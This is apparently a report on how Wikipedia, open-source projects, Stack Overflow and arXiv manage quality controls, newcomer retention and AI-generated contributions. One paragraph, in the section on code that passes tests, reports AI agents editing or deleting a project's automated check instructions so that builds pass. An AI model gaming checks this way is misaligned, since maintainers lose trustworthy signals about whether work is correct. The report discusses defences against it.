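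| 5% | 90% | 54 | 47 | 6 |

Moving from the first setting to the second removes 18 more vandal edits, but also about eight more good ones. Moving to the third removes only 12 more vandal edits and about 38 more good ones, so almost half of all the edits the bot removes at that setting are good.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If *p* is the probability that an edit is vandalism, the bot should remove it when

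*p* / (1 − *p*) > harm of removing a good edit / harm of leaving vandalism for a person to find.

Suppose that removing a good edit is 20 times as harmful as leaving a bad one, perhaps because the good edit's author is new and may never return. The bot should then remove an edit only when the probability that it is bad is above about 95%. A cautious setting works well on Wikipedia because volunteers also watch for vandalism. The choice would be harder for a project where nobody looks for what the bot misses.

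Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied what happened when ClueBot NG, Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot, stopped working. The bot broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. During the breakdowns, the time it took to revert edits almost doubled. Fewer of the edits made in those periods were reverted at the time, but people and other tools eventually made the remaining reverts.

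The bot's breakdowns are better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of projects before and after they adopted Travis CI, because vandals are unlikely to have changed their habits each of the four times the bot broke down. The result suggests that the bot mainly got vandalism removed sooner. That is still valuable, because if 600 people an hour read an article, an insult that stays up for ten minutes instead of five reaches 100 readers instead of 50. The bot also saves volunteers the time it would take to do the same work by hand.

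Bots seem to help less with problems that take more than reverting an edit to fix. *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems* measured how long 4,473 quality problems in Wikipedia articles took to resolve after they were detected. The number of bots that edited the article made no difference by itself. Problems were resolved faster when more people took part, including people who had never edited the article. They lasted longer when editors cited Wikipedia's policies to justify their changes, though this may be because people cite policies when they are already arguing.

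The two studies are reasonably consistent. Geiger and Halfaker measured the time from a bad edit to its removal, which a bot can shorten by spotting obvious damage within seconds. The later study measured only the time after somebody had noticed the problem, when much of the bot's advantage had gone.

### Code that passes and still isn't wanted

Tests check only what someone thought to specify. Suppose a shop gives 10% off orders above €100, and its only tests check that a €200 order becomes €180 and a €50 order stays the same. A program that takes €20 off every order above €100 passes both tests but charges the wrong amount for nearly every other order above €100. If an AI agent misunderstands the rule and writes both the program and the tests, the tests will contain the same mistake and the program will pass them.

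Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, still sees many AI-generated pull requests to Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, that do what their authors intended but solve the wrong problem, solve one that no user has, or treat a symptom instead of the cause. He acknowledges that people write such code too. In one case, several contributors sent separate patches to make DataFusion handle particular kinds of nested query. Each patch added a special case and introduced new bugs that made the program return wrong answers. The maintainers eventually stopped accepting the patches and began to design a general solution.

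Lamb also describes a change that he merged only after much work on its form. The original code and tests came to more than 1,200 lines, and it was hard to see what the change did. The version he accepted had 191 lines and made the new behaviour obvious. The shorter version would not have scored better on a test suite, but whoever maintains the code for the next ten years will certainly prefer it.

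Few of the pull requests that maintainers call slop seem to fail basic automated checks. In the study by Raskin and colleagues, maintainers gave a failed build as a reason for only 2.4% of these pull requests.

Among the flagged pull requests, Raskin and colleagues describe one that edited the instructions for a project's automatic checks and another that deleted them, so that the build would pass. They suspect that the contributors had lost control of their agents. An agent told only to make the build pass can repair the code or remove the check, and removing the check may be easier. Projects can guard against this by taking the instructions from their own copy of the code and requiring a maintainer's approval for any change to them. Tests need the same protection because an agent can delete them just as easily.

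### When the gates get crowded

Computing capacity can also run short. DataFusion used to test every contributor's pull request on capacity that its parent organisation, the Apache Software Foundation, received from GitHub, and jobs always started within a minute or two. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by the middle of October. According to Lamb, jobs waited more than seven hours to start on some days that autumn.

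That delay affected everyone, including trusted long-standing members. DataFusion solved it by running the tests in contributors' forks, using the capacity GitHub gives them, and test times in the main repository fell back to minutes. The change is fair because people who send more pull requests now use more of their own allowance. However, contributors control their forks and could alter the checks, so a project that relies on these results should rerun the tests itself before merging.

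### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change and comments on it much as a person would, so it can look for faults that nobody has written a test for. In *A human in control* (2026), Stenberg writes that review bots are not good enough to replace people, who catch different things and keep a change in line with the project's design. He adds that when human reviewers can find nothing more to criticise in a complicated pull request, a bot often finds another problem or two. Sometimes the bot is wrong and the maintainers dismiss its comment, but more often than not the problem is worth fixing.

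Stenberg told RedMonk earlier in 2026 that he didn't believe in "fighting AI with AI". He was objecting to programs that try to detect whether an AI wrote something, which he considers both hopeless and beside the point. His objection applies less to review bots, which look for faults in the code regardless of who wrote it.

Using an AI reviewer as a first filter is riskier than using it as a second opinion. Take again the maintainer who receives 60 pull requests a week, of which 18 are useful, and has time to read 20. Suppose an AI reviewer lets through 90% of the useful ones and 30% of the others:

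- useful: 18 × 0.9 ≈ 16
- useless: 42 × 0.3 ≈ 13

She now picks her 20 from about 29 pull requests and can expect to find 11 useful ones, compared with six if she picked from all 60. That is about as good as reading known users' work first, and strangers keep an equal chance. But the filter rejects about two useful pull requests a week without anyone seeing them. If it tends to misjudge the same kind of contributor, such as people who write awkward English, she won't find out unless she regularly reads a sample of what it rejected.

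Adding another AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20 out of 100 flawed pull requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second catches 16 of the 20 that the first missed, and four get past both. If they run on the same model, the second might miss 15 of the same 20 and catch only five.

The problem is worse when the model reviewing the code also wrote it. A careful contributor asks her agent to check its work before she submits it, so the model has already removed the faults it can recognise. It tends to overlook the ones that remain, so a maintainer who runs the same model may get a confident approval despite them. A model from another company, or a conventional tool that works differently, would be a better check.

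Lamb writes that as the number of pull requests grows, maintainers increasingly approve changes seemingly because a coding agent has approved them, and that code quality has suffered. A change can therefore have a human approval without any human having thought about it. Lamb now tries to review approved pull requests before they are merged, and he asks for changes far more often than he used to. In one pull request, long comments made the code hard to follow. He asked the author to read the comments and rewrite them in their own words, and after a few rounds the pull request had shrunk from 1,526 added lines to 1,164.

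## Do stricter controls drive newcomers away?

Wikipedia offers the best chance to measure how many good newcomers a community loses to stricter controls, because its software stores every edit and its volunteers sharply tightened controls from about 2006.

Wikipedia's editors had good reason to tighten controls. In *Wikipedia and the End of Open Collaboration?*, Hill and Shaw estimate that damaging edits rose from about 5% of all edits to English Wikipedia in 2001–2004 to around 30% in 2007, or at least 20,000 a day. The number of active editors (registered users who made at least five edits a month) peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began a long decline.

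### Wikipedia's lost newcomers

Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, investigated whether the new controls had contributed to that decline. The main rival explanation was that newcomers had got worse, in which case rejecting more of them would be a sign of health. To test this, they took a random sample of 100 new editors from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers examined the newcomers' first sessions of edits without seeing the dates, and put each person into one of four groups:

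- vandals who meant to harm or offend
- people who did damage for fun
- people who tried to help but didn't succeed
- people who made valuable contributions.

All five raters judged the same 100 newcomers as a test. They often disagreed about which group a newcomer belonged to, but 93.6% of their ratings matched the general view on whether the newcomer was acting in good faith, which covers the last two groups. The study therefore relied on that simpler distinction.

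The share of newcomers acting in good faith fell from 92.2% in the first half of 2005 to 79.8% a year later, then stayed roughly level. What happened to these people changed much more:

| Good-faith newcomers who | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing two to six months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

Well-meaning newcomers kept arriving, but a smaller share of them stayed, and that share did not recover. Each percentage is based on only about 80 people, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

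Halfaker and colleagues also used a statistical model to compare individual newcomers. Among 1,708 good-faith newcomers, those whose edits were reverted in their first session had about 40% lower odds of staying, after adjustment for how much they had edited and when they had joined. Those whose work was deleted had 55% lower odds. Newcomers who received a message from another editor had nearly twice the odds of staying, but this may partly be because people who stay longer have more time to receive one.

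These results are correlations, although the paper's subtitle says that Wikipedia's reaction to popularity "is causing its decline". Editors probably revert the clumsiest edits most often, and someone who finds editing difficult may leave even without being reverted. The blind ratings help to rule out vandalism as the explanation, but not this difference among well-meaning people.

The paper's own figures also limit how much of the loss reverts could explain directly. Suppose a revert in the first session always drove a newcomer away. In 2006, the 93.9% who avoided one must then have stayed at a rate of

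25.6% ÷ 0.939 ≈ 27.3%.

If the 81.8% who avoided one in 2007 had stayed at the same rate, overall survival would have been

0.818 × 27.3% ≈ 22.3%.

It was actually 11.7%. The extra reverts in first sessions therefore account directly for at most 3.3 of the 13.9 percentage points lost, or about a quarter. Later reverts, deleted articles and more complicated rules may explain some of the rest, but so may causes unrelated to governance.

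### Faster tools and fewer answers

Among good-faith newcomers whose edits were reverted, the share reverted with automated tools rose from zero in 2006 to 40% by 2010. Most tool-assisted rejections of newcomers were made by people operating programs, rather than by fully automatic bots such as ClueBot NG. One of these programs, Huggle, shows volunteers a series of suspicious edits to approve or reject with a click.

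By custom, a Wikipedia editor who disagrees with a revert raises it on the article's discussion page, and whoever made the revert replies. Halfaker and colleagues measured how often experienced editors replied to newcomers. Those who reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Users of Twinkle, which adds shortcut buttons to the browser, replied 53% of the time on average, but Huggle users replied only 7%of the time. Bots never replied, although 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion after an automated revert.

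Twinkle also speeds up reverting, so automation alone can't explain the gap. Huggle's design encourages volunteers to move straight on to the next edit, but it may also attract people less interested in talking to newcomers.

There is weak evidence that tool-assisted reverts discourage well-meaning newcomers more than ordinary reverts do. The model estimates that tool-assisted reverts reduce these newcomers' odds of staying by a further 88%, but the margin of error runs from 3% to 99%. The estimate for all newcomers, about 49%, is much more precise, but that group includes the vandals the tools are meant to catch. Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge that without the tools, volunteers would have had far more work and quality would probably have suffered.

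### Who can change the rules?

Wikipedia's rules also became harder to change. In 2005 the community introduced a formal process for proposing policies. It accepted 27 of 217 proposals that year and 24 of 348 in 2006. After that, the acceptance rate stayed at about 7.5%, while the number of proposals fell every year, to 16 in 2011. Editors also became more likely to revert changes to existing policies, especially those by newer members. Many people instead wrote essays, which offer non-binding advice.

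These trends mean that the people with the most influence over the rules had joined before those rules existed, so if a rule was driving newcomers away, they would have struggled to get it changed. The trends don't prove that established editors were protecting their own power, because a mature set of rules should need fewer changes and newcomers are more likely to misunderstand it.

### The same pattern on other wikis

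In 2018, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated most of these tests on large wikis hosted by Wikia, now Fandom (*Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*). There were 769 wikis, according to a summary by the research group (Community Data Science Collective, *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'*, 2018). Many covered television series or video games.

The average wiki gained active editors for three or four years and then began to lose them. Newcomers became less likely to stay as the wiki aged. Those who had an edit reverted in their first session had about half the odds of staying, almost exactly the estimate for all newcomers to Wikipedia. Policy pages also became harder to edit, particularly for newer members. The wikis started in different years but declined at similar ages, so an outside event such as the rise of Facebook is unlikely to explain the decline.

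TeBlunthuis and colleagues couldn't test the effect of automated tools because bots had reverted too few newcomers. They also didn't rate newcomers' good faith, because they didn't know many of the subjects or languages. They warn against drawing causal conclusions.

The results also give some reason to doubt that rejection is the main cause of decline. Rejection was much rarer on these wikis than on Wikipedia, but they declined anyway. The rejection rate rose in the first year, stayed level, and rose again only in the fourth year, when the number of editors was already tending to fall. The researchers say that existing work, including their own, doesn't satisfactorily explain why communities rise and decline.

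Hill and Shaw point out that the Spanish and Hindi editions of Wikipedia rose and declined in a similar way to the English edition, with only a fraction of its articles. This makes it less likely that Wikipedia declined because it needed fewer people once volunteers had written the obvious articles.

### When wikis required accounts

Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, come closer to isolating the effect of a control. They studied 136 Wikia wikis that suddenly began requiring an account to edit. For each wiki, they compared the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for the existing trend. The table shows their estimates for a typical wiki.

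| Weekly figure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that somebody later reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

Requiring accounts prevented 34 bad edits a week on the wiki, but it also prevented 208 other edits, or about six for each bad one. Hill and Shaw say seven, apparently because they divided all 242 edits by 34. The finding that new accounts increased is unreliable because it depended heavily on the largest wikis.

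An edit that nobody reverts isn't necessarily good, so Hill and Shaw also measured how much of the text people added lasted through later revisions, which fell by 44%. Less vandalism presumably meant fewer repairs, but that could account for only about 34 of the 208 missing edits.

Unreverted edits by people who already had accounts also fell, by about 37%, although these people only had to log in as usual. Hill and Shaw suggest that even poor contributions from unregistered visitors had given regular members something to work on. For instance, a visitor might add a clumsy paragraph about a new episode, and a regular would then rewrite it. The data couldn't show whether this explained the drop.

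The wikis' administrators had asked for or agreed to the requirement, possibly during an unusual burst of activity that would have died down anyway. There was no comparison group to rule this out. The effect also varied, with unreverted edits falling on 86 wikis and rising on 50.

An experiment described in Meta-Wiki's *Research:Value of IP Editing* supports the main finding. People were asked, but not required, to register before editing. New registrations tripled, but overall productivity fell by 25% because fewer people finished their edits. Productivity still fell by 15% when the page made it clearer that they could continue without an account.

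### A restriction that didn't reduce retention

The strongest counter-evidence comes from English Wikipedia. For six months from 14 September 2017, only people with ten edits and an account at least four days old could publish a new article directly. Everyone else saw a page that offered a place to practise, suggested tasks and help writing a draft for review. They could still edit existing articles immediately.

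Wikipedia's *Autoconfirmed article creation trial/Post-trial Research Report* compares the trial's first two months with earlier years. The trial had no measurable effect on how many people registered or how much they edited. Retention, the share of new accounts that edited in both their first and fifth weeks, was 3.3%, up from 2.8% in the same months of 2014–2016. Retention had already been rising, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the trial had caused the increase.

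Fewer advertisements, attacks and other unsuitable pages appeared among the encyclopedia's articles. The quality of the other new articles did not change. The volunteers who check new articles had less to do. Their backlog, which started at more than 14,000 articles, shrank considerably, mainly during a special effort in December and January.

Much of the work moved to the volunteers who review drafts. Meta-Wiki's *Research:Autoconfirmed article creation trial* reports that reviewers received 137 submissions a day instead of the expected 53.9, or about 5,000 extra drafts over two months. The review queue grew faster than in any earlier period the researchers examined.

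Kudpung (2018), a Wikipedia administrator who favoured the restriction, reports in *ACTRIAL wrap-up* that reviewers noticed a large increase in unsuitable new pages when the trial ended. Editors then voted 207 to 26 to make the restriction permanent, and it returned on 26 April 2018.

One reason the trial didn't reduce retention may be that it left newcomers plenty to do. On the Wikia sites, visitors without an account couldn't edit at all. On Wikipedia, newcomers could start editing at once, and those who qualified within a month to publish articles typically qualified in four days, the minimum.

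The earlier system had also been harsh. *Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, 2014) reports that experienced editors typically deleted unsuitable new articles within 30 minutes, even if the author was still working on them. Being sent to a draft page may have been no more discouraging than having an article deleted so quickly.

The trial could also have missed some harm. Suppose one in ten of the newcomers who would normally have stayed came to write an article, and half of those left instead. Overall retention would fall only from 2.8% to 2.66%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The official report leaves open whether promising contributors arrived, found they couldn't create an article, and left.

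### The trouble with drafts

Only about 1.2% of pages created as drafts were eventually published, according to the official report. Many probably didn't deserve to be, but Espresso Addict, an administrator quoted in Kudpung (2018), checked a very small sample and found reviewers rejecting potentially viable articles for trivial faults of style. Any editor could have fixed these faults in a published article, but a draft's author had to fix them alone, often without knowing how.

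Schneider and colleagues had studied the draft process before the trial. They found that 65.5% of reviews took place within a day, so slow reviews were less of a problem than they had expected. A bigger problem was that newcomers never submitted 29.4% of their drafts. Drafts also attracted fewer collaborators than articles published immediately, partly because Google didn't index them and other articles didn't link to them. Other editors criticised reviewers who accepted a bad article, which gave reviewers a reason to be strict.

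Schneider and colleagues conclude that review before publication made newcomers less productive. The number of lasting articles per new author did drop in February 2011, but the steep rise in drafts only began around the middle of that year, so something else probably contributed.

### From edits to pull requests

A pull request is more like a Wikipedia draft than an ordinary Wikipedia edit, because a maintainer reviews it before publication and the author usually has to make any corrections herself.

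Fogel describes contributors starting with small patches on their way to becoming maintainers. If a project's maintainers never read a newcomer's first patch, that person is unlikely to send more.

A rough calculation can show which controls would make a project lose the most future maintainers. Suppose 1,000 newcomers each send a pull request, the project merges half of them, and 20% of the newcomers whose work it merges keep contributing. Suppose also that a rejection halves the odds of continuing, as the wiki studies would suggest if the link were causal. Then 11% of the newcomers whose work it rejects keep contributing. Finally, assume that one in 20 of all those who continue eventually becomes a maintainer.

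| Situation | Newcomers who keep contributing | Future maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| The project merges 50% of first pull requests | 155 | about 8 |
| It merges 41% | 147 | about 7 |
| It merges 50% but turns half of the newcomers away unread | 78 | about 4 |

The fall to 41% is similar to the one Afroz and colleagues estimated for one-time contributors in 2025. On these assumptions, rejecting somewhat more pull requests does little damage, but refusing to look at newcomers' work does a lot.

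A rejection could have a larger or smaller effect in open source than on a wiki. Someone who spent a weekend on a patch may resent losing it more than a Wikipedia reader resents losing a sentence, but someone who relies on the software has a reason to try again. The figures for one-time contributors can't show which effect is larger, because nobody in that group came back, including those whose work the project accepted.

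### Delaying, teaching and excluding

A control delays newcomers if they can get past it by waiting or doing some ordinary work. It teaches them if it helps them do better next time, and excludes them if nothing they can reasonably do will get their work read.

GitHub's exemption of older accounts from pull request limits delays newcomers, as Wikipedia's four-day rule did. Delays do least harm when newcomers have something useful to do in the meantime. But even a small obstacle can stop people who only want to make one quick correction, as account requirements did on Wikia. Wikis get much of their value from such people. A compiler project probably depends on them less, so it can tolerate a longer delay.

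Teaching newcomers is hard to do well, even though it sounds like the best option. In 2018 the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, set up a team to encourage newcomers to edit. The team built a Newcomer Homepage where people could learn how Wikipedia works and find ways to contribute. Bayer (2024) reports in *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors* that the largest experiment so far with such features found mostly no effect. A project therefore can't assume that a friendly welcome page will make up for a harsh rule. Comments on a newcomer's own patch may teach her more, but they take up the reviewer time that the rule was meant to save.

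Closing every outside pull request, as tldraw did, excludes everyone who hoped to contribute code. Other controls can unintentionally have nearly the same effect. Vouch gives strangers a way to contribute, but only if a volunteer answers their requests. Wikipedia's drafts were supposed to give beginners a protected place to learn, but very few drafts became articles.

### How long the damage takes to show

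On Wikipedia, the share of good-faith newcomers who stayed more than halved between early 2006 and early 2007. Headlines about volunteers leaving first appeared in 2009, according to Schneider and colleagues, and Halfaker and colleagues published their explanation in 2012. Meanwhile, readership kept growing and the encyclopedia kept improving, so most people had no reason to suspect a problem. Hill's research team has found that successful volunteer-written sites typically start to produce less new content after five to seven years, according to the University of Washington (2025).

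A shortage of maintainers would also take time to appear. Even Jia Tan needed about 14 months to gain direct access to xz's code, so projects that began restricting newcomers in February 2026 would not expect to see the full effect on recruitment yet.

Open-source communities could look for earlier signs that they are losing newcomers by tracking how many people contribute for the first time each month and what share contribute again within six months. This return rate would have shown Wikipedia's editors by the end of 2007 that they were losing well-meaning newcomers much faster than before.

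## How have Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and arXiv handled AI-generated text?

Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and arXiv already had detailed rules and experienced volunteers when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. arXiv hosts researchers' preprints, which are papers that usually haven't been peer reviewed by a journal. Volunteer moderators screen them before they appear. All three communities soon received text that took seconds to generate and much longer to check. Stack Overflow changed its rules within days, while Wikipedia and arXiv made most of their changes from 2025 onwards.

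### Stack Overflow's ban and the moderators' strike

Stack Overflow relied on readers' votes to sort good answers from bad, and on volunteer moderators to remove spam and deal with misconduct. ChatGPT made voting less reliable, because a reader has to know the subject or try the code to notice a mistake in a confident answer. In December 2022 the moderators temporarily banned answers generated with ChatGPT. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* reports that they considered these answers convincing but too often wrong, and therefore harmful to people looking for help.

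The moderators enforced the ban by deleting suspicious posts and suspending the people who posted them. At the end of May 2023, the company that runs Stack Overflow and its sister sites told them to stop in nearly all cases. It said its analysis showed that they were failing to identify AI-generated posts properly and might be treating people from some countries unfairly. Philippe Beaudette, a vice president at the company, told IT Brew that detection tools had an "alarmingly high rate of false positives" (*Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 2023). The use of these tools had coincided with a sharp rise in suspensions of people who had posted little or nothing before.

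On 5 June many moderators went on strike. In an open letter, they argued that the company was letting false information and plagiarism spread. Volunteers who ran the spam detector SmokeDetector switched it off in support, according to DevClass. Beaudette said only 22% of moderators had joined, while one striker told IT Brew that the 127 moderators involved made up most of the network's most active teams. Both claims could be true if a minority of moderators did most of the work.

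The technology investor Prosus had bought Stack Overflow in 2021, and a commercial owner has good reason to worry about driving away new users. Moderators cared more about keeping answers reliable, and they had to clean up the bad ones. The company's concern about false accusations was also reasonable. More data could not easily have settled the argument, because nobody knew for certain which posts an AI had written. Moderators also disputed part of the company's case, and one wrote that, at least on Stack Overflow, they had not used automated detectors as their main evidence.

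The strike's negotiators reached a settlement on 2 August 2023. Moderators could again remove a post if it showed one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones. Some arithmetic shows why several weak signs can be enough. Suppose 10% of posts are AI-generated, and a certain sign appears in 60% of those but only 10% of posts by people. Finding the sign multiplies the odds that an AI wrote the post by six:

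- one sign: 1/9 × 6 = 0.67, a probability of 40%
- three unrelated signs: 1/9 × 6³ = 24, a probability of 96%.

The second figure is right only if the signs are unrelated. Someone who learned formal English at school may show all three for the same reason, in which case the second and third signs add little evidence. This is one way a rule based on style could be unfair to people from particular countries.

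The company had been willing to publish the signs of AI-generated text, but the moderators asked it to keep them secret. Secrecy makes AI-generated posts harder to disguise, but it also makes it harder for innocent people to defend themselves.

Stack Overflow's ban remained in force after the dispute. As of July 2026, its *Policy* (2026) prohibits all use of generative AI in posts, including to reword an answer. Sister sites set their own rules, according to a participant in the Python forum discussion *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*.

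Volunteers and Stack Overflow clashed again in May 2024, when the company made a deal to give OpenAI access to the site's content. Some users deleted their answers in protest, and the company suspended them, according to *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*. The company had a fair argument for keeping the answers, since other people relied on them. But contributors could see that it was selling OpenAI access to their work while forbidding them to post text generated by OpenAI's models.

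### Fewer questions

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has also fallen steeply since 2022, but this is weak evidence of whether the ban worked. Programmers can now get an immediate answer from a chatbot, with no risk of having their question closed as a duplicate.

Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated this effect in a 2024 study by comparing Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to those sites. Post quality, measured by votes, didn't change significantly. That is mildly encouraging for the ban, which was in force for nearly all of that period, but the study wasn't designed to test it.

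Stack Overflow has partly escaped the overload that software projects face because it has lost users. The site now receives fewer questions, so it needs fewer moderators.

### Wikipedia looks for invented references

Wikipedia's editors normally discuss an unsuitable article before anyone deletes it. Wikipedia's *Criteria for speedy deletion* lists the only cases in which an administrator may skip the discussion. This restriction matters because only administrators can reverse a deletion. In August 2025 editors added AI-generated pages that no person had reviewed to the list, because people could generate articles faster than editors could discuss them. One editor told 404 Media for *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* that being able to generate bogus content quickly is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly."

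An administrator needs clear evidence to use the new rule. One kind is text the chatbot addressed to its user, such as an offer to expand the article. Another is a reference to a book or paper that doesn't exist or is unrelated to the subject.

Editors also keep a much longer list of signs of AI writing. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* mentions dashes, curly quotation marks, overuse of "moreover" and promotional words such as "breathtaking". Editors can use these signs to find suspicious pages, but the signs alone aren't sufficient proof under the deletion policy.

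Invented references are better evidence of AI use than writing style is, for two reasons. Editors who look up the same book will usually agree on whether it exists, but they may disagree about whether a paragraph sounds like a chatbot. An invented reference is also a serious fault no matter who wrote it, so an editor who wrongly concludes that an AI was responsible has still removed a page that its author hadn't checked.

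Detection software would be a weaker basis for deletion. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff set two detectors so that they wrongly flagged about 1% of articles written before modern chatbots. The detectors then flagged more than 5% of new English articles, which is good evidence that AI-generated articles had become more common. But an administrator who deleted every flagged article could delete up to ten human-written ones for every 1,000 new articles.

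Looking for clear signs misses most of the problem, however. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, checked articles by its own participants that a detector had flagged. It reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that only about 7% had invented sources, but more than two-thirds cited real sources that didn't contain the information in the article. Someone has to get hold of the source and read it to discover that.

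### From unreviewed pages to all AI-written text

English Wikipedia tightened its rules three more times in less than a year:

| Date | New rule |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Administrators may delete unreviewed AI-generated pages without discussion |
| November 2025 | Editors shouldn't use AI to write new articles from scratch |
| March 2026 | Editors may not use AI to write or rewrite any article text, with two exceptions |
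| By June 2026 | Editors may remove a known AI user's contributions without checking each one |

Wikipedia's November rule allowed people to add AI-written paragraphs to existing articles. Many editors had regarded it as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that administrators were receiving more and more reports about AI and that editors "were being overwhelmed". More than 40 editors joined the discussion that led to the March rule, and they overwhelmingly supported it. The German edition had adopted a similar ban in February, with almost two-thirds of voters in favour.

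Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two exceptions, which let editors use AI to lightly copyedit their own writing and to translate articles from other language editions. In both cases, the model is not supposed to supply the facts. An editor must still check the result, because a model tidying a sentence can change its meaning so that the cited source no longer supports it.

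Wikipedia's ban is broader than most open-source AI policies, but editors need evidence to enforce it. Some people write like a chatbot without using one, so the guideline warns against rejecting text for its style alone. Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* notes that editors should instead consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's content policies and look at the author's other recent edits.

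The newest rule deals with people who have already added a great deal of AI-written text. Under Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, editors can undo such a person's contributions without reviewing them individually, provided that

- the person is blocked or has largely stopped editing
- the contributions match the timing and pattern of edits that were very probably AI-generated
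- the edit summary links to a discussion that justifies the removal.

If the person was the only significant author of a page, an editor can propose deleting it, and an uninvolved administrator reviews the case after five days. Anyone may restore the material, but they must first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

Suppose someone has added 200 passages, 170 of them bad, and each takes 15 minutes to check. Volunteers would need 50 hours to review them all, or an hour and 40 minutes for each of the 30 good passages saved. Under the new rule, those 30 are lost too unless somebody cares enough to restore them. Earlier rules mostly required editors to find a fault in text before removing it, but once a person has a record of AI use, whoever wants to keep their text now has to check it.

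These changes are surprising because Wikipedia's policies had become hard to change after 2006. This time established editors were doing the extra work, so they had both the motive and the influence to act. How well the rules have worked is less clear, because editors can count the pages they delete, but nobody knows how much AI-written text remains, especially if contributors have removed the obvious signs.

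### arXiv asks others to check first

arXiv's moderators are specialists who decide whether a paper is suitable, without reviewing it in detail as a journal would. Authors may use AI as long as they report any significant use, and each author takes full responsibility for everything in the paper. For a long time, a newcomer with an email address from a university or research institute could often submit without anybody vouching for her.

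The first major restriction came in October 2025, when arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Review articles survey earlier research, and position papers argue for a view. A chatbot can produce a passable survey from existing papers without anyone running an experiment or proving a result. The rule saves arXiv's moderators work by relying on journal and conference reviewers, who are mostly unpaid too.

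On 21 January 2026, arXiv stopped letting new authors qualify to submit with an institutional email address alone. Under the version of the rule described in *Math Endorsement*, a newcomer qualifies automatically only if she has such an address and has already co-authored a paper on arXiv. Otherwise she needs an endorsement from an established author in her field who has enough recent papers. The endorser should know her or look at her paper, but doesn't have to check that it is correct.

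A doctoral student can ask her supervisor for an arXiv endorsement, but someone without academic contacts has to write to strangers, who may be getting many such requests. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus says generative AI has brought him more of them, and he requires applicants to pass three tests, starting with a verified LinkedIn profile. One independent researcher complained about the system's unequal effects in an *Open Letter* (2026). After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv's support staff replied that "we cannot make exceptions".

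Endorsement doesn't stop established researchers from submitting bad AI-generated papers. In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and a leftover instruction to replace made-up data with the real numbers. Like Wikipedia's speedy-deletion rule, the ban punishes proven carelessness and doesn't require guessing whether a person or a model wrote the text.

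Dietterich said that after their bans ended, authors would need a peer-reviewed venue to accept their papers before they could post them. But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) in July that only some authors would face that condition, depending on why arXiv had suspended them, and that it would typically end after three papers.

Critics quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* doubted that arXiv could apply the rule consistently. The article also cites a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in preprints from 2025. A program can help find these, and arXiv uses a detection algorithm. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there are many possible tools, but that testing and installing them takes a lot of work, and they soon become outdated as AI improves and authors adapt.

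### Two papers a month

Submissions to arXiv kept rising, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests, more than one for every five papers. From 1 October 2026, arXiv therefore let each person submit at most two papers a month and have at most three under consideration at once. It called the limit a "stopgap" while it improved its moderation tools.

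Dietterich defended the cap on grounds of fairness. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), he said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and using up moderators' time, which could delay other people's good papers for days or weeks.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of research entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have, not on how much science people do. A researcher who uses AI and automated laboratories may have more than two genuine results a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit. This objection will become stronger if AI helps more people do good research quickly. For now, most researchers write fewer than two papers a month, and anyone over the limit can post the extras elsewhere.

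The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all of its authors, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

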